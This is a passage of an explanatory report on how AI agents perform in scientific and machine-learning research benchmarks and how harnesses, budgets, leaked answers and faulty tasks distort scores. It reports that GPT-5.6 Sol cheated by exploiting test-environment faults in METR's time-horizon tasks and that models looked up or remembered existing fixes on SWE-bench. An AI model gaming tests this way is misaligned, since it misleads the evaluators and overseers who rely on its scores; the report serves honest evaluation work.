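One explanation is that Astra improved mostly at long tasks in which it can run something, see it fail and try again. That improvement would raise its score on Terminal-Bench-Science but not on a benchmark that asks for one written response. The choice of tasks also explains part of the contrast, since Terminal-Bench-Science's maintainers picked ones that were hard for Sol.

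Flaws like the one in the tumor rubric may also limit achievable LifeSciBench scores to well below 100%. Scores from practicing scientists on the same rubrics would help show whether they do, but the published comparison covers only models. Outsiders are even less able to judge MedChemBench because it is internal to OpenAI. As with GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's comparison leaves out the Claude Fable models.

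OpenAI cautions that LifeSciBench measures ability on self-contained tasks, not a model's effect on research. Astra's small gains over Sol are therefore only weak evidence that it would be no better at finding drugs, and even large gains would have been weak evidence of an improvement.

### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in phages. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists had asked Claude to search a DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and narrowed more than 200,000 genes to 20 that deserved a closer look.

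One agent noticed a row of short, repeated DNA sequences beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people gave the initial instructions and did all the laboratory work, while the agents decided which leads to follow.

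The scientific claim is modest. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* points out that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, so the new part is the pattern beside it. Early experiments suggest that ART might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but nobody knows what it does or has shown that it can edit genes. Anthropic published the work as a preprint, without peer review.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. He had used Claude for much of that time. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says he shared key findings with Claude and worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, that it hadn't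 trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

These statements don't contradict each other on whether ART was new. Mestre's group in Copenhagen hadn't published, so the system could have been known to them and still new to the literature. If his account is right, his group found the system first, but that wouldn't show that Claude had help.

Mestre's group and Anthropic's could have found the same thing without either copying the other. Mestre says his group analyzed the same experimental data from 2022 that Anthropic says its agents found for themselves, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian news report. Two groups looking for unusual features in the same data may well notice the same one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a Stanford team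 had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

Information could also have reached the agents through training, as Mestre fears, although NDTV notes that there is no established evidence of this. Or biologists who had heard about related work might have unintentionally steered the search through the instructions, and The Irish Times reports that Anthropic didn't describe the precise prompts it used.

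As in the test with Penadés's bacteria, a model produced a finding that a research group had made but not published. Penadés and his colleagues planned theirs as a test, chose what to tell the system, and could compare its answer with their own. With ART, nobody deliberately kept the answer from the model, so outsiders have to work out what it might have seen.

Mestre's dated drafts could establish who found the system first, but they can't show how Claude found it. To help show this, Anthropic could release the full prompts and the agents' records, and let an outside auditor search the training data for Mestre's material. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before he shared his findings. If that model found the same pattern, Claude's finding could be explained without training on his work. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, because an older model might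 be worse at the search.

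## Machine learning research: ideas, experiments and papers

Machine learning research needs no laboratory, so an agent can do a whole project on a computer. It can propose a way to train a model, write the code, run the training and measure the result. Researchers have tested agents on tasks ranging from a single experiment to a complete paper. The agents' performance depends heavily on which decisions the testers make for them.

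| What the agent receives | Tests | What the agent must decide |
|---|---|---|
| A goal and a way to score it | MLE-bench, RE-Bench, PostTrainBench | How to reach the goal |
| A published paper | PaperBench | How to rebuild the paper's method |
| A question with a hidden answer | FIRE-Bench | Which experiments to run and what they show |
| An open question or a broad topic | The AI Scientist, unpublished research questions | All of this, and what counts as a good result |

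### A fixed goal

OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. It compares each agent's score with the original human leaderboard to determine whether the agent would have won a medal. In the first results, OpenAI's o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of competitions.

RE-Bench, also from 2024, compares agents and human experts on equal time budgets. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, built it from seven research-engineering problems, such as making a program run faster on a GPU (the kind of chip that trains AI models). With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents tried many solutions quickly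 but gained less from extra time, so which group scored higher depended on the time budget.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger part of AI development called post-training, which turns a base model that has only learned to continue text into an assistant that follows instructions. Agents were given a small base model, one benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on a single GPU, and they chose the data and the training method. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations.

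In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the coding of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model that initially scored zero on the coding benchmark. Claude's first attempt at training, on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time at 38% after nearly six hours. Claude then cut the set to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file that stopped the model from loading, and the model reached 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in model fees.

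The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of benchmark *i* is proportional to

*w*ᵢ = 1 / (*official*ᵢ − *base*ᵢ)

where *official*ᵢ is the score of the version that the model's developer post-trained. Under this rule, closing the whole gap on any benchmark adds the same amount, about 6.2 points. The overall score therefore tracks the average share of the gap that an agent closes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in March 2026, 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official versions. It closed about 36% of the gap on average, but the share varied widely.

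| Benchmark | Base models | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official versions | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Coding | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
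| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |

The 61% for science questions is misleading. Guessing would score 25% on them, and the base models score lower only because they often fail to answer in the required format. Much of the gain probably came from teaching the models the format. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models worked examples, without any training, the overall score rose to 18.1%.

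Agents sometimes train a model to beat its developer's official version on a single benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google used far more computing power, but it was building a general assistant, while the agent could sacrifice every other ability for this one.

Newer models do much better, at least on one base model. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-4B scores 4.5% and the official version 44.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5%, which is 79% of the way from the base score to the official one, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.8%. These figures aren't comparable with the 23.2%, which covers four base models. Individual results are also erratic, and Kimi K3 scored 58.9% on coding but zero on function calling. The agent's software also affects scores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training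 with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise them by organizing the agent's work, for example by keeping a shared pool of the datasets it finds.

### From 3 times to 52 times faster

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

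Training that took an hour would take 20 minutes at 3 times the speed, 15 minutes at 4 times and 69 seconds at 52 times. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and cautions against expecting such gains in real training. It considers the comparisons between models, and with the researcher, more informative, and these show a large improvement within a year. A human figure for a longer period would also be useful, because people in RE-Bench gained more from extra time than the AI agents did.

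Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives later results on what appears to be the same task. Claude Mythos 5 reached 69.6-fold and Opus 5 reached 68.5-fold. Anthropic also introduced a harder version that starts from already optimized code, on which Opus 5 reached 14.2-fold and Mythos 5 only 8.4-fold. The original task may therefore no longer separate the best models.

A separate Anthropic project, on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, left more of the research to the agents. The strong model trained this way was scored on a scale where 0% is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem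 and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to mitigate alignment failures, a goal that people usually assign to researchers. Alignment failures are bad behaviors in a model, such as deceiving people or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy). The study covered ten, all measurable with public benchmarks.

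For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, chose a method, wrote it up and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and shared the results with all five agents. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train the model on a stronger model's answers.

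For each benchmark, the program calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 42%, but the geometric mean is 26%. A method scores zero if it leaves any benchmark unimproved, so agents can't succeed by fixing only the easiest one. A method also fails if it clearly damages the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

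For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never worked on. The chosen methods also helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size.

For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose ideas. They proposed 30, covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues tested and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. At about $4 per agent per hour, five agents would cost $128 for that time, not counting the GPUs, while the researchers earned $150 per hour.

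Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. A researcher who saw such a result might have fixed the idea by changing one setting. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. Scores vary by chance, so the highest of 150 probably benefited from luck. The study is good evidence that agents can search many methods cheaply, but weak evidence that their typical idea is better than a researcher's.

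Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the agents had read the same literature in both cases and could drop the human idea after giving it a fair try, so the experiment tested only whether starting from a human idea helped.

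The agents' ideas varied little. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach with precedent in earlier work. In additional runs, a filter accepted only methods that a model judge rated as novel. The winning sycophancy method then scored 64 for novelty, compared with 39 without the filter and 36 for the human ideas. Its benchmark score stayed about as high, but it did worse in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

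Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an alignment test, close to the released model's 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of test to improve its data, and the test covered only the ten failures.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no such score. Without one, agents could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither they nor people notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to work that is hard to check.

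### A paper or a question as the starting point

OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tests how well agents can reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference. Given a paper, the agent must write its own code and run the experiments, without using the authors' code. Rubrics written with the papers' authors split the work into 8,316 items, which a model grades. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

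An agent can earn partial credit without reproducing the paper's main finding. The task is still much harder than rerunning a study with its original code, which is what CORE-Bench tests. Anthropic reports that models went from about 20% on CORE-Bench in 2024 to saturating it 15 months later.

FIRE-Bench (2026) gives the agent only the broad question behind a published study. The agent plans and runs its own experiments, and the scorer compares its conclusions with the published ones claim by claim. The best agents in the first results had an F1 score below 50 out of 100. Unlike a model that only writes a hypothesis, the agent can collect real evidence. But as in other hidden-answer tests, it can lose points for a correct conclusion that differs from the published one.

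### Complete papers in peer review

The AI Scientist (2024), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, was an early system for automating the whole research process. It proposed an idea, ran experiments, wrote a paper and reviewed it. It started from code that people had written for each topic. Its successor, AI Scientist-v2 (2025), did not need this code.

Sakana AI submitted three of the successor's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, where reviewers didn't know which papers a system had written. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Workshops usually have lower acceptance standards than the main conference. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main program of ACL 2025, a major language-processing conference. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

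Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, give two reasons why a paper's acceptance is weak evidence of research ability. First, reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Second, developers can submit many cheaply produced papers and report only the successes. If each poor paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would have a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana AI avoided this problem by disclosing how many papers it had submitted.

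Later systems can produce interesting findings, but much of the evidence for their quality comes from their developers. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forms and tests hypotheses about how AI models work. In one project, the system trained a model to behave unsafely in a chemistry laboratory, kept only that model's safe answers, and trained a second model on them. The second model gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of safety questions that included images, compared with 20.3% without this training and 18.3% after training on safe answers from a normal model.

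*Mechanist* beat Claude Code and an AI Scientist system at reproducing 16 papers and proposing hypotheses, but its developers designed the benchmark. Expert ratings of its hypotheses, like those of other research ideas, can fall once someone runs the experiments. Four case studies can't show how often the system's projects succeed.

### Unpublished questions, graded by the people who studied them

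Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. Researchers who had worked on the submissions then graded the agents' papers, acting as conference reviewers.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables, no longer resemble the data it usually receives. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, GPUs, open access to the web and $3,000 for model fees.

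The reviewers rejected both papers. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. Both would also have broken the conference's nine-page limit. Before seeing the results, twelve of the study's collaborators had forecast the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing GPU servers and wrote code to reproduce every result. People stepped in only to patch a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The forecasters had been too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

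The agents also started with good hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own early ideas, but ran into trouble when those ideas failed. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial changes to the data. It then spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

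Both agents had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, not by redesigning the experiments. They treated a fatal flaw and a minor complaint as about equally important. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. Because both papers were poor, we can't tell from the study whether the AI reviewers could recognize a good one.

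To check whether the harness was the problem, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Sol improved on the earlier attempt by finding real data to test its ideas on, but it made no new contribution. It spent the $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing its best one properly.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, as they acknowledge. They released the reviews and many of the agents' records so that others can check their interpretation. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them to present failed experiments as a finding. These limitations don't make the rejections look unfair, but they leave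 open how agents would do on other questions. The study also didn't test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Why the results agree

Agents beat researchers at speeding up training code and reducing known alignment failures, but couldn't write an acceptable paper. This could be because engineering and goal-setting are separate abilities. The agents did the engineering well in all three tasks, but in the first two, people had already chosen a number to improve.

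An agent needs much less judgment when it has a number to improve. An agent working on sycophancy could try an idea, see a low score and try another the same day. The TabPFN agent had to decide which data would be a fair test, how many failures justified giving up and whether its paper was worth publishing. The AI reviewers said its drafts were weak, but it still had to work out which criticism mattered most and what to do about it.

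The difference between the tasks also explains why Chen and colleagues found that agents didn't need human ideas, while Kirgis and colleagues thought agents lacked creativity. The agents had reasonable first ideas in both studies. For the alignment failures, the choice among about 150 methods depended mostly on their scores, much as AlphaEvolve relies on a verifier to choose among candidates. For the NeurIPS questions, the agents had to think of a better experiment after the first ones failed, and they mostly didn't.

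Goal-setting is only one possible explanation. Producing a paper for a leading conference is harder than improving a small model's score. The paper must also be original, whereas a familiar method can reduce sycophancy. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became stuck on their first approach.

Testers could tell these explanations apart by giving the TabPFN agent a collection of real datasets and a score for detecting changes in them. If the agent then found a good detector, its main weakness would have been designing the test. If it still failed, the problem might require a better idea than current agents can produce.

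### Developers' own measures

AI companies also report how much of their own research AI does, but outsiders can't easily check these figures. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It acknowledges that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks that estimate is also too high.

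The *System Card* for Opus 5, from July, reports that Anthropic had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. Anthropic found that the gains were mostly in engineering execution, not research judgment.

Large gains in coding and a small gain overall can both be real. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

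This is Amdahl's law, which Anthropic also cites. If AI did half of a project 52 times faster and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about twice as fast. If AI sped up 90% of the work that much, it would finish about 8.5 times as fast. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from trying many incremental changes, which would make *p*, the share of the work that AI speeds up, large. But it also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, so the slow part includes code review as well as choosing goals.

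Anthropic tried to measure judgment directly by asking models what to do next at 129 moments when one of its researchers was about to follow an unhelpful direction. A Claude judge that could see how the work turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always followed the model would therefore replace many good decisions with worse ones, and one who followed it selectively would have to recognize an unhelpful direction before taking it.

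## How harness, budget, leaked answers and cheating change a score

Whoever runs a benchmark chooses the software around the model, the model's budget and which attempts count. These choices can change a score as much as a new model does.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and goal of each game by acting and watching what happens, which is a small version of forming and testing hypotheses. People can solve all of the games, and the score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline.

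ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record gets too long, replaces the record with a summary (compaction).

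| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Within the Standard harness, it also scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Perhaps the harness discarded Astra's private reasoning, whereas with reasoning off Astra had to write out its work in the notes.

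OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

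Astra's 62.7% is the right figure to compare with other models' scores, because Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% also come from the Standard harness. The 99.9% is a better guide to what Astra can do in software that keeps its reasoning, as OpenAI's own products do. OpenAI's launch table put the 99.9% beside the other models' Standard scores and mentioned the different harness only in a footnote. This made Astra's score look 13 times as high as Sol's, when it is eight times as high on the same harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison with Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage.

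OpenAI argues that testers should use the same settings as its customers. OpenAI clearly benefits from higher scores, but the argument has some merit. Even a shared harness can favor some models, because deleting earlier reasoning does more harm to a model trained to rely on it. ARC Prize replies that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games even under these conditions, and it now publishes both scores.

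### Tokens, agents and attempts

A larger budget can also raise a score. Anthropic varied how many tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) Claude Opus 4.6 could use on each BrowseComp question. Accuracy rose substantially as the limit went from one million to ten million. Most questions didn't need the full allowance, so the gain came from the hardest ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a higher limit. A small budget can therefore hide much of the difference between two models. At the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 was 20 points more accurate than Opus 4.5.

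Opus 4.6 scored higher on BrowseComp with its separate thinking mode turned off, and Anthropic reported the scores from that setting.

Another way to use more compute is to run several agents at once. Anthropic had one agent divide up the question and pass the parts to other agents, which did the searching. In Anthropic's corrected figures, this team scored 86.6% and the best single agent scored 83.7%. The lead is only about three points, and the team may have used more tokens, since each searching agent had its own context allowance. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a team does better with the same number of tokens.

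Repeated attempts raise pass@k, but often by less than one might expect. On WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of shopping sites and other web applications, Opus 4.6 solved 68.0% of tasks on one attempt and 74.0% on at least one of five. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, five attempts would have solved 99.7%. Most of the failures were on tasks that the model failed on all five attempts, and solving those would take a better model rather than more attempts.

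The choice between pass@k and pass^k can change a ranking. Anthropic ran its models three times on a revised version of Toolathlon. Claude Opus 5 solved 80.6% of tasks on average, 87.0% at least once (pass@3) and 73.1% all three times (pass^3). Claude Opus 4.8 solved more tasks at least once (88.0%), but fewer on average (79.9%) and fewer all three times (71.3%). The benchmark has only 108 tasks, so these gaps amount to one or two tasks, and either ranking could be due to chance.

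A score should also be reported with its cost. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 scored 26.0% at maximum effort and 24% at medium effort, where it cost $0.89 per task, or about $3.70 per completed task. At medium effort, it beat Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 at less than half their cost. A table of best scores would hide this, and OpenAI's launch table lists each model's highest score at any effort. Picking the highest of several noisy results also favors models that had more tries. A spending limit can also determine whether a solution counts as a success. On FrontierMath Erdős, a $405 solution did not count because it exceeded the $300 limit.

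### Answers the agent can look up

An agent with web access can find the answers to a test while taking it. SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, is especially exposed to this because its tasks come from changes programmers have already made to real projects, so the finished solution may still be in the project's records or online.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured the effect by cutting off both sources of existing fixes. gmagazine and Hyrax (2026) report that Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. With both sources available, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successes. These looked-up successes made up about 55% of all tasks, yet the score fell by only 14 points. If all the lost tasks were ones where the model had looked up the fix, it could solve about three quarters of the looked-up tasks unaided. Looking up an answer is therefore weak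 evidence that the model needed it. But the 87.1% would still overstate how well the model handles bugs that nobody has fixed.

Testers can block the obvious routes to leaked answers. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes giving the agent a copy of the project without its history and blocking GitHub, the site that hosts most such projects. The Center warns that these measures may be incomplete. Blocking the whole web would be safer, but it would make testing web research impossible.

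For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, Anthropic blocked a list of sites, had a model flag attempts that seemed to have found the answers, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. For BrowseComp, an improved check later found three cases that the first check had missed in the best single-agent run and 11 in the multi-agent run. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions, the model still got eight right. Each correction lowered the score by 0.24 points, far less than the 14 points on SWE-bench Pro. Neither correction accounts for leaks that the newer check also missed.

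These measures wouldn't have caught τ-bench's leak, because the harness itself supplied the answers.

Keeping tasks private gives better protection against leaked answers, and comparing scores on private and public tasks can reveal a possible leak. In MCP-Atlas, every model except Kimi K2.5 scored higher on the public half. The average gap was 5.2 points for Google's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's. It was larger for OpenAI's models and smaller for the open models. Bandi and colleagues treat these gaps as a reason for an audit, not as evidence of contamination.

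A gap between public and private scores may not come from leaked answers. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the company Harvey, passes a piece of legal work only if it meets every criterion. Opus 5 passed 23.6% of the public tasks in Anthropic's test and 11.7% of the private ones in Harvey's. But it met about 94% of the criteria in both, and leaked answers should have raised that share on the public tasks too. The private tasks may have more criteria, or the difference may come from Anthropic's harness, which offered fewer tools and graded some damaged files more generously.

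### Cheating and attempts that don't count

The largest disagreement over a single model's score concerns GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates of Sol's horizon from the same set of attempts at software tasks.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
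|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This suits someone deciding whether to rely on the model, since work that exploits a fault in the test is useless outside it. But it may understate the model's ability, because Sol might have completed some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids assuming that Sol would have failed, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval runs to more than a year of round-the-clock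 work. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do.

Any estimate this long would be uncertain even without cheating, because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview had an earlier result of at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks either behind that model or far ahead of it, depending on how cheating is counted.

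METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR thinks the wording of the task and the harness's instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Better detection would change the first two estimates, since any cheating that METR missed counted as success.

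Testers face a similar choice when an attempt breaks for technical reasons. Toolathlon's leaderboard counts attempts that produced no record as failures, while Anthropic's figures exclude them, which is why Anthropic's scores for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are about three points higher than the leaderboard's. Counting crashes as failures is reasonable if the agent caused them, but not if the testing software did.

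### Faulty tasks

An honest attempt in a good harness can still fail because the task itself is faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

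The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that rejected working solutions. One task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. The test required a new function called `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the request, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the test checked for things that were not in the request. One request described a single bug, but the test covered three.

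The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If models could solve none of them and the other tasks had no faults, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best model had reached 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included details from a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. A higher score on this benchmark could therefore mean that a model remembers more of the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

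Five months later, it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer study. A review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Neither group examined the other 445 tasks closely, so the true number could be higher.

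The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it could not have exceeded 70% if 30% of the tasks had been impossible. Some tests are so loose that they can raise scores by accepting incomplete solutions, and the engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Models could also have passed some unfair tests by finding or remembering the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories.

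The effects of these causes can therefore hide one another. Fixing overly strict tests would tend to raise scores, while blocking access to leaked answers would lower them, so a benchmark that did both might have much the same average but rank the models differently. Keeping tasks private makes leaks less likely but also stops outsiders from finding faults, which is a reason to let an independent auditor see them.

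### From a test score to practical use

Correcting all of these problems would still leave the evaluation gap between test results and practical use. Research often lacks the clear goal, fixed environment and checkable result that benchmark tasks usually have. ARC Prize makes this point about its own benchmark, whose games follow fixed rules and have definite endings.

A score can also measure something narrower than its name suggests. An 11-hour time horizon means that an agent fails half the time on software tasks that take a person 11 hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out. A researcher who left the agent alone with an 11-hour project would have to check everything it produced.

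Checking a model's work can take up much of the time the model saves. The median task in Harvey's legal benchmark has 56 criteria, so work that meets 94% of them misses about three, and the supervising lawyer doesn't know which.

A score can also understate how useful a model is, as when a harness deletes the model's reasoning or a test rejects working code. A researcher can get a more relevant estimate by giving an agent several problems she has solved but not published, with the software and budget she would use in practice. Ten such problems wouldn't be enough to rank the leading models, but they would show how much correction the agent's work needs.

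For a score that somebody else has reported, it helps to check:

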